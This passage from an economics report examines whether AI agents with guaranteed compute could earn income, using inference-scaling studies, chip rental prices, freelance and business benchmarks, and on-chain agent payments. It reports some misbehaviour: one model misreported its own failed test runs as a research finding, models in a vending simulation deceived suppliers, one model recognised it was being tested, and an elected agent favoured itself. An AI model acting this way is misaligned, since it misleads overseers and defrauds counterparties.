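The task-based half of Epoch's estimate is 5 to 50 workers per H100-equivalent. The older chip does about a tenth as much here as that would suggest. It is poorly suited to long sessions with a large model. The newer chip runs 41 times as many agents but draws more power, so it runs 24 times as many per megawatt. The workforce of a holder with a guaranteed megawatt could therefore grow 24-fold when the grantor replaced the hardware, even if the terms of the guarantee stayed the same.

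The real advantage is probably smaller. NVIDIA tuned the software for its new chip, while Artificial Analysis set up the older one itself and warned that more tuning might improve its score. The measured power covers only the processors and their memory, so a megawatt that also had to supply the data center's cooling and networking would run fewer agents. The two companies also list different speed targets, with slowest tiers of 20 and 30 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis has since changed its main result to total tokens per second per megawatt, per chip and per dollar of rental, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Tokens per dollar is the most useful of these for valuing a guarantee, because it reflects what the holder would give up by not renting out its chips.

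The next generation of hardware may bring another jump. NVIDIA claims in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that its Vera Rubin system delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300. These were early results that an outside firm was still reviewing.

### Thinking longer about one problem

Workers per chip is an average over many separate tasks. Returns are lower when a system keeps adding compute to a single task. METR describes an agent's ability as a curve of its score at each level of spending, and finds that on most tasks today the curve flattens sooner for agents than for people. As a result, agents often outperform people on small budgets but fall behind them on large ones.

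METR (2026) measured how much work compute buys on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. By March 2026 contestants had cut the time to under 86 seconds. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of skilled labor, worth roughly $2,500. METR then gave several AI models the same problem and let them spend more than $10,000 on it, including the chips for their experiments. It looked for the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement, and below which the agent achieves more for the same money.

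The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of them. At the human rate, $3,000 buys a speed-up of 1.2%. The rest of the agents' budget bought less than the same money would have bought from people.

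Running the agent twice doesn't double the gain. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them clean, so a second copy finds no apples left there. People can reach higher, so their extra effort keeps producing gains for longer. This limits what a large compute guarantee can do on any one problem, because the holder's copies all have the same abilities.

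The newest models may be able to do harder tasks than the ones METR tested. The Decoder points out that METR's test left out several models released by the time of its report, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says needs 26% fewer steps than its predecessor for similar performance. Needing fewer steps would reduce the compute used on tasks that models can already do, but wouldn't necessarily let them do harder ones. Evidence on whether models can do harder tasks comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

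| Test | Usual token limit | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

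On the medical test, using more than 600 times as many tokens barely improved performance. In mathematics, using ten times as many produced a sizable average gain, although that average covers only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. Newer models generally did more with a large token budget, mostly because they solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. They did not always use fewer tokens per solution.

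Much of the difference between fields seems to come from whether an agent can check its own work. A program either passes its tests or fails, and an agent that sees a failure can try something else. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens raised scores by 15.5 points for models that found out whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points for those that didn't. A system selling medical advice would do better to use extra compute to answer more patients than to think longer about each one.

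Longer tasks need more compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. On AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising the limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, increased the length of task that the best models could do with 80% reliability about sevenfold, from about two hours to 14. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

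A sensible holder would therefore spread its compute over many tasks and stop working on each one when another chip-hour would add less value than it costs to rent. The holder of seven chips could probably find enough tasks, but a holder of a million would need a vast number of customers, or problems that benefit from long thought.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

The longest tasks that AI can do have been getting longer very quickly, and people disagree about whether they have also been getting more expensive. METR's standard measure is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate it by timing human experts on each task and fitting a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. The measure does not include what the agent spends.

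In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord divided an agent's cost by the hours a human would take to do the same task. He read the costs off a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against its budget. At their cheapest points, which he calls sweet spots, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. Beyond the sweet spot, the hourly cost climbs steeply. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as METR's human engineers. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially along with time horizons, which would make the longest tasks AI can do increasingly unaffordable.

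He also noticed that the prices for the OpenAI models looked too high. METR had estimated them from the prices of an older, very expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower.

The reply to Ord uses METR's records of individual runs, and its method avoids a second problem with his. Ord divides the most an agent may spend on any task by the length of a typical task at its limit. But that budget has to cover the few successes on very long tasks that help push the time horizon up, so in effect he divides the cost of a four-hour task by an hour and a half. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10.

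Among successful runs on tasks near each model's time horizon, AI has cost roughly 3% as much as human labor, and that ratio has not risen from one frontier model to the next. Time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024 with no cap on spending, and almost as fast when a run counts as a success only if it costs less than 1/32 of the human wage.

The reply is more convincing about the trend, but 3% understates the cost of a finished job because it leaves out failed attempts, and agents may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap. METR's review of ways to measure ability includes a simple correction, the *cost of pass*, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, 3% becomes 6%. At the same failure rate, if a failure typically cost ten times as much as a success, it would be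 33%. In both cases, agents would still be cheaper than people on tasks of this kind.

Ord's rates are closer to the cost of tasks at the limit of what a model can do. Those tasks are a poor use of compute for anyone who has other work to sell, so a holder of guaranteed compute could leave them to people or to better models.

### Why compute rents for so little

At Epoch's median rate, a chip-hour does nearly five hours of human work. Epoch puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour, so people would cost $240 to $490 for the same work, or 90 to 180 times the chip's rent. Even at Epoch's lowest figure, they would cost 5 to 10 times the rent. In Restrepo's theory, a worker's wage can't exceed the cost of the compute that replaces them, so if chips could replace engineers completely, engineers' pay should have fallen sharply or chip rents should have risen sharply.

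Neither has happened, probably mainly because models can do only part of the job. An engineer also decides what to build, finds out what colleagues need and takes responsibility when something breaks, so an employer can't replace one by buying only debugging from a machine. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, which would do between half a day and six days of human work at GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks. Apple pays for the tokens on top of an engineer's salary, which suggests that they make the engineer more productive but don't yet replace one.

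Narrow coverage also holds down the rent, because the price of a chip-hour depends on the least valuable use that still gets chips. Suppose the world's chips can do 5 million hours of human work a day, but models can do only 1 million hours of $100-an-hour work well enough to sell. The other chips summarize web pages or chat with people for $1 an hour. Buyers who need the $100 work don't have to pay much more than $1 an hour, since plenty of chips are available at that price. The savings go to the firms that use AI and, where those firms compete, to their customers. Very little goes to the chips' owners, including any AI system with guaranteed compute.

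The cost of checking an AI's work lowers what buyers will pay for compute, especially when attempts often fail. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour, an agent succeeds at an hour-long task half the time, and each check takes the engineer ten minutes. The firm needs two attempts on average and spends $33 on checking, so it would pay up to $33 in compute for each attempt, which is still far above the price. But if a check takes half an hour, two checks cost as much as doing the job by hand, and the compute is worth nothing to that firm. Checking costs can therefore rule out AI for whole categories of work while making little difference in others.

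Better reliability would remove many of these checks, but nobody knows how close it is. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord discusses an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted two curves to METR's data. The curves fit almost equally well, but the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability is 20 times as long on one as on the other. The longer an agent or a person has been working on a task, the less likely they are to fail in the next minute. This effect is stronger in people, so a person with the same 50% time horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks.

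Fees for access to a model explain much less of the gap, a factor of two. Epoch guesses that OpenAI sells its GPT models at a gross margin of 50%, so about half of what a customer pays goes to running costs. A system with guaranteed compute but no right to run a leading model could use one with published weights, such as Kimi K2.6, which Epoch thinks its maker sells close to cost. In May 2026 that model was about as capable as GPT-5 had been the previous August, and its output tokens cost less than a seventh as much as those of GPT-5.5. The system would avoid the fee, but many others could supply the same kind of work.

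Limited demand may have kept rents low in 2025, but that explanation is becoming weaker. Epoch calculated that the newest NVIDIA chips in use at the end of that year could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text the model had to read first. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so shortages would appear, starting with the long sessions that agents need. The demand figures are rough because they mix cheap tokens from small models with expensive ones from large models.

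Rental prices are consistent with a growing shortage. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, and on-demand chips of every type sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise partly to the coding agent Claude Code and the popularity of open models. List prices were still climbing in October 2026, when IntuitionLabs found H100s at $3.99 an hour from the cloud company Runpod, up from $3.29 in August, and at $5.97 in prepaid blocks from Amazon. Newer chips cost more. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median posted price in November was $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024 and $1.60 for the group that includes the H100.

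These increases are small compared with a 90-fold gap, but the shortage could also change what chips are used for. Epoch expects everyday users to move to smaller models while the largest ones go to the most productive work, such as coding. Fewer chips would then go to $1 uses, and a buyer with $100 work would have to outbid other buyers with valuable work. Rents and the income from a guarantee would therefore rise towards the value of the labor that compute replaces, even if the holder's own model never improved.

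## Controlled tests of AI systems earning and trading

An estimate of how many hours of human work a chip can do doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the result. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can earn money by giving them jobs that clients once paid people to do, simulated shops to run and trading accounts to manage. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field lacks good benchmarks that count both what an agent earns and what it costs to run, so most scores are a better guide to possible revenue than to profit.

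### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to a paying market. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI puts the median much lower, at about $200 for 11.5 hours of human work.

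In the Remote Labor Index, an agent gets a client's brief and files and must deliver the finished job. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version at least as good. The best agent reached 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* came out in 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The highest score is now 41.3%, by Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

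The automation rate measures neither revenue nor profit. If Fable 5.2's 99 successes were worth the average $600, they would have brought in about $59,000, though the projects it did well may have been cheaper than average. The rate also excludes the agent's costs. In the July tests the Center capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. If Fable 5 had used the full $150 on every project, it would have spent $36,000 to earn about $22,800. It spent less, because the Center set the caps high enough that most runs would finish without reaching them.

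Extra compute seems to help if some of it goes to reviewing the work. The Center added a second agent that opens the finished files, checks them against the brief and sends them back until it accepts them or the money runs out. This improved results, but the Center has not yet carefully studied how scores change with the budget.

On coding tests, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but the Center found no such pattern in RLI. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music that a skilled person writes down quickly. Someone with spare compute could pick jobs that pay for days of human time but take a model minutes, at least until competitors noticed the same jobs.

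A harder problem is knowing which finished jobs are good enough to send. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it until its acceptance rate on older models' work matched that of the human evaluators. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. An agent that relied on this judge would have disappointed its clients on at least 65% of the jobs it sent out. In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to discover this, and current agents are bad at using such software.

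### Office work and the standard of an employer

GDPval, a test by OpenAI, also compares AI output with professional work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched experts on it while the effects on the economy remained muted. The same model completed only 2.5% of RLI projects. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and expected progress on them to go along with real usefulness. However, they thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. AA-Briefcase, a newer test by Artificial Analysis, uses longer projects that resemble real office work. Fable 5.2 meets 66.1% of its grading criteria.

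Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the output as they would an employee's. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models under study.

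The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. When Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a graphic, it cluttered it with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart.

None of these tests measures earnings, and a score of 65% doesn't translate into 65% of a salary, because an employer who has to find and fix the remaining errors may pay very little for the draft. Earnings probably rise in jumps, as models become good enough at one task after another. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

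### What one project would earn

Qu and colleagues split the running costs in the break-even condition into model use, tools, cloud services, transaction fees and retries. For freelance work one should add the cost of checking. Leaving out transaction fees and counting cloud services as tools, the expected net earnings from one project are

price × success rate − (model + tools + retries + checking).

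At RLI's median price of $200 and Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, expected revenue is $82.60 per project. Hypothetical costs are $50 of compute for the first attempt, $5 for tools, $10 of compute for restarting runs that crash, and $15 for a person to spend half an hour checking the result. These add up to $80, leaving an expected profit of $2.60.

A guarantee that covered the $60 of compute would raise this to $62.60. But at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, the system could have rented out the same 22 chip-hours for $60. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates, including the best RLI scores of 2025 and July 2026.

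| Success rate | Net, paying for compute | Net, compute guaranteed | Renting out the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −$75.00 | −$15.00 | $60.00 |
| 15.8% | −$48.40 | $11.60 | $60.00 |
| 41.3% | $2.60 | $62.60 | $60.00 |
| 60% (hypothetical) | $40.00 | $100.00 | $60.00 |

A system that pays for its compute needs a 40% success rate to break even, while one with guaranteed compute needs 10%. A system allowed to rent out its guaranteed chips would do so until its success rate passed 40%.

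At the average price of $600, a system with a 41.3% success rate would clear an average of $168 per project even without guaranteed compute. That margin would attract other systems using the same model. If they all had these costs, they could bid the price down to $194 ($80 divided by 0.413) before anyone lost money. The holder of guaranteed compute would then clear an average of $60 per project, an amount equal to the rent.

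Retrying rejected work would not help much. A complete second attempt, with tools and checking, costs $70 and is worth making only if it succeeds more than 35% of the time. Projects a model has already failed are likely to be harder than average, so its success rate on them may well be below 35%.

### Running a simulated shop

A freelance project ends when the client accepts it, but an early mistake in running a business can cost money for months. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested how models handle this by having them run a simulated vending machine, which involved ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some got into what Petersson calls "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. The failures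 were not clearly linked to when a model's working memory filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the cause.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, starts a model with $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers ask for refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads the September 2026 results with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as the best model.

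Andon Labs also runs an arena in which several models operate vending machines at the same location. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the results for three models, averaged over six solo runs per model and four arena games.

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance with two rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
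| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

With only three sellers, competition cut the final balances by 12% to 27%. The sample is small, but a drop would be expected when sellers share a fixed number of customers. GPT-6 Astra, operating alone, multiplied its capital by 31 in a year. This looks less like compounding than it might seem, because one machine can sell only a limited number of drinks and there was no second machine in which to invest further profits.

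The balance is closer to profit than any figure in RLI because it is what remains after stock and fees. Model costs are large by comparison. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, and the price in its instructions is $100 per million. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million, the output tokens alone would cost $2,400 to $4,000, or about five to eight times the $500 starting capital. A system that had to pay this from its starting capital might run out of money before its sales picked up, whereas guaranteed compute would keep it running through those first months.

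More compute does not reliably raise the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 did best at its "high" effort setting and worse at the maximum. General ability doesn't guarantee a good result either. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the best model on RLI, came only 12th here. It identified the scenario as a possible test and recalled details of the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and complaints as exam questions, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Its rank may therefore understate how well it would run a real shop. However, Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money.

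Other balances may be too high. Andon Labs found that all three models in the table deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. These suppliers were simulated. In a real market, some of this income would disappear because suppliers could sue or stop selling to the models.

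### Trading

Trading may be an attractive use of guaranteed compute because a trader needs neither a reputation nor a client to accept its work. Qu and colleagues list it among the ways an agent could support itself, and cite several projects that built agents to trade shares and cryptocurrency. Trading tests measure profit in dollars, but the results are easy to misread.

A test of a trading agent should first compare its return with that of an index fund. If the agent gains 12% while the fund gains 15%, its owner earns three percentage points less than they would have by buying the fund, which requires no compute. The test must also use prices from after the model's training data ends, because a model that has read about a crash can sell before it happens.

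Luck is the bigger difficulty. Suppose an agent's true advantage over the index is *e* points a year, and the gap between the two varies by σ points from year to year. After *T* independent years, the average gap has a standard error of σ/√*T*. For the advantage to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, the test must last

*T* = (2σ / *e*)² years.

With an advantage of 5 points and a variation of 20, this comes to 64 years. In a three-month contest, luck alone would typically put an agent 10 points ahead of or behind the index. Running 50 copies through the same three months adds little evidence, because they all face the same market. Skill can be distinguished from luck much sooner in a strategy that makes many small, unrelated bets than in one that buys and holds a few popular shares.

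Model fees matter most for small accounts. An agent that uses $10 of compute a day spends $3,650 a year, which is 36.5% of a $10,000 account and 0.04% of a $10 million one. A published return that leaves out these fees can show a gain where a small trader would have lost money. Guaranteed compute would remove the fees, but trading profits would still depend on the size of the account. An advantage of 5 percentage points in annual return on $10,000 is worth only $500 a year, while renting out the compute would bring in $3,650. The account would need more than $73,000 for trading to earn more than renting. For a system that used all of its 5,000 chip-hours a month on trading, that threshold is about $3.3 million.

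Copying the trader does not get around this. An agent might work out that a share selling for $10.00 is worth $10.50, in a market where buying 1,000 shares pushes the price up by 5 cents. If ten copies of the agent each buy 1,000 shares in turn, the first pays $10.025 per share on average and gains $475. The second pays 5 cents more per share and gains $425. The tenth gains $25 and brings the price to $10.50, so an eleventh would gain nothing. Together the ten copies make $2,500, about half of what they would have made if each had found its own bargain. If they all sell at the same moment, they push the price down and lose some of that gain.

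Copies that sell work also drive down its price, but each contract they draft is useful to somebody, while a trading insight stops being profitable once the price reflects it. Returns above the market average must also come from investors who earn less than the average, and those investors can stop trading or hire the same model. If the model is wrong about the share, all ten copies lose at once, so a large group is hardly safer than a single trader with the same amount of money.

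### Agents that need energy to keep running

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built the test that comes closest to a system paying for its own compute. Six identical agents, all running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model, share a simulated world for 25 days. Each starts with 38 units of energy, loses 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every call to the model, and stops permanently at zero. Three cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units appear each day, and a program checks the answers. The agents can send messages, vote and give one another energy, but nobody tells them how to behave.

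In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. At the stated rates, their 18,349 model calls and 791 agent-days of life used about 3,840 units, so their earnings covered only about a quarter of what they used. They ran mainly on their starting energy and lasted 11 days on average. The available puzzles could have supported them if they had solved more, since one 34-unit puzzle a day would have covered the roughly 29 units that all six agents in a world used daily.

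The agents traded with one another, making 86 transfers that totaled 135 units, and many of these kept a recipient alive for another day. In a separate world with no paid work, agents talked and governed a shared supply of energy but never transferred any. When an elected agent could assign the puzzles, it gave more of them to itself, and work and energy were distributed less equally than when the system assigned puzzles at random. But the elected agent also left fewer days without any assignment, so concentrating power had some practical benefit for the group.

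Another variant, run in four worlds, resembles a compute guarantee. Zhang and Shang kept the energy accounts but removed their consequences, so no agent could run out and stop. All the agents survived to day 25, and transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1 because nobody needed rescuing. But the agents competed more intensely over who got the puzzles, even though the energy they were competing for no longer had any use. They promised one another access to work 36 times and traded votes for it, and the longest time an agent went without work grew by almost four days.

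The simulation covered only four worlds, and the language models may have been imitating people, since their training data includes a great deal about human elections. The simulation also lacks most of what would let an agent turn income into power. Rewards for puzzles are fixed, so there are no customers to win and no competitors to drive prices down. An agent can't buy a better model, run a copy of itself or invest its energy at a return. The charge for a call is the same however long the model reasons, and Zhang and Shang did not vary the size of the energy budget, so the results measure profit but can't show whether more compute would have raised it.

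## Records of AI agents that hold and spend their own money

Since 2024, people have given some AI agents real money, usually in cryptocurrency, and let them decide how to spend it. Unlike agents in a simulation, these agents deal with real customers who can refuse to buy and real websites that can ban them. The records contain well over a hundred million payments by software, but very little income that AI systems earned by working.

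### How an agent pays

An AI agent can't normally open a bank account, but it can use a cryptocurrency wallet. A wallet holds a secret key, a long number that software uses to sign transfers. A network of computers checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. The network doesn't check who or what signed, so any program with the key can spend the money. Qu and colleagues therefore consider such wallets a necessary part of an agent that supports itself.

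Most agents pay in USDC, a *stablecoin* that the company Circle issues and promises to redeem for one dollar. Circle can freeze the USDC at a particular address, so an agent that holds the key may still be unable to spend the money.

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that makes payment part of an ordinary web request. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. A purchase has four steps:

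1. The agent asks a server for something, such as market data or an answer from a language model.
2. The server replies with the code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for that amount, and the agent repeats its request.
4. A company known as a facilitator checks the signature, records the transfer on the blockchain and pays the network fee. The server then delivers.

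The agent needs no account with the seller, and nobody has to approve the purchase. Most x402 payments run on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. The median x402 payment there was 0.6 cents in August 2026, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). Recording a payment on the blockchain cost about a fifth of that.

Agents most often buy the use of a language model, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). An answer might cost 2 cents and a piece of code 8 cents. So software with a wallet can already turn money into compute, as premise 4 of the conversion argument requires, though only a few cents' worth at a time.

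### What the payment records measure

In its October report, *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September 2026 (cited in Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). There had been about 1,500 in mid-2025, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, and more than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

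Chainalysis also found that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Around 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón reads this as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work and not just for experiments. The repeat deposits also suggest that few of these agents support themselves, since an agent that covered its costs from its own earnings wouldn't need its developer to keep adding money.

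TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis firm, got a much less impressive result from overlapping data. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) found $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements (completed payments) on three blockchains since May 2025, an average of 26 cents each. Hodge began by removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which cut the total by about half, to $25.6 million.

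Hodge then applied two tests to the remaining payers. The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also requires that this pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Possible agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money ($1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% ($154,000) under the strict one.

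Chainalysis counts payments on x402, which it chose because Coinbase built the protocol for agents. Hodge instead counts dollars and tries to separate agents from ordinary scripts, which leave identical records. A simple program that bought the same exchange rate every minute would add 1,440 payments a day to Chainalysis's total but nothing to Hodge's estimate of agent spending, because the price it pays never changes. Hodge's method is better for judging economic power, which depends on money rather than the number of transfers. But Hodge acknowledges that the method would also exclude a real agent that kept buying from one fixed-price service, so the true share could be higher than 7.5%.

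The number of payments is also easy to inflate. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million settlements on Base over 280 days. Facilitators pay the network fees, which came to only about $356,000 for all of these settlements, so a trader can send money back and forth almost for free. The study traced where each wallet got its money and where the payments ended up, and classed 21% of the settlements as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circled within a closed group. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then all stopped within the same two seconds.

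Another 64% of settlements passed between wallets that appeared to be linked, usually because they shared a funder. In one group, a funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of what it received back to the funder. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that some linked payments may be the internal bookkeeping of a legitimate company that manages wallets for its customers. Real customers could be behind those payments, but none are visible on the blockchain. At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million that changed hands could be genuine trade, and only $188,000 can be shown to have gone from an apparently unconnected payer to a service in Coinbase's public catalog.

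Other counts use different rules. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total for x402, while *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) covers only payments through one kind of settlement contract on Base. Each average in the table is the total value divided by the number of payments.

| Source | What it counts | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FintecDaily | x402, all blockchains, to September 2026 | over 165 million | over $50 million | about $0.30 |
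| Hodge | Known facilitators, three blockchains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
| Ling and colleagues | Known facilitators, Base only, to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.32 |
| Visa | x402, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
| *Web3 x AI Agents* | One type of contract on Base | 432,913 | $130,171 | $0.30 |
| Bitquery | All payments of the same technical form, five blockchains, August 2026 alone | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | $142 |

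Bitquery's total is so large because the signing method behind x402 is older than x402 and has other uses. Nearly nine tenths of the money went through one contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains. The other totals are closer together but still differ. Ling and colleagues counted almost as many payments on Base by June as Chainalysis did by the end of September, so Chainalysis presumably uses a narrower definition.

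Hodge found that much of the trading volume in late 2025 looked like purchases of newly created *memecoins*, cryptocurrencies that people buy for the joke or in the hope that the price will rise. Hodge estimated that the agents themselves moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. At $2.74 per chip-hour, $11,000 would rent about 4,000 chip-hours, less than the 5,000-hour monthly guarantee in earlier examples.

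### Agents that try to cover their costs

Payment records reveal more about spending than about profit, but they do show sellers' revenue. On Base, 54,383 addresses received a payment in August 2026, and Bitquery found that the median one collected $2.50 that month, too little to rent an H100 for an hour. Fewer than 6% of the sellers active in July received anything in August, but about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 that took ten or more payments in July were still trading the next month. The blockchain doesn't show which sellers are AI agents. Many are probably ordinary services that people built, so these figures don't measure what AI agents earn.

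The Automaton project made breaking even a condition for an AI agent to keep running. Conway Research, a company founded by the entrepreneur Sigil Wen, released the software in February 2026. An Automaton creates its own wallet when it first starts. The person who launches it normally supplies the first money, and after that it is supposed to find paying work. It pays for its server and its use of language models in USDC. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and does less, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

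An Automaton's situation is the opposite of having a compute guarantee. It can't wait out a month of low earnings, and it has the strongest reason to cut back on thinking when it most needs a good idea. A guarantee would help with both problems, but the agent would still have to find customers.

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of what Automatons earn. Their wallets are public, but deposits alone don't show earnings, because $100 from a customer looks the same as $100 from the owner's second wallet. An auditor would have to trace where the payers got their money, as Ling and colleagues did, and check that the agent delivered something in return.

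Qu and colleagues, writing two months after the release, found little evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. They cite one report of an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, a week of continuous work would cost $168 and leave $32 of the $200. At $2 an hour, the agent would lose $136. Even a profitable week would be weak evidence of a profitable year, since a platform can change what it pays or decide that it has enough machine-written posts.

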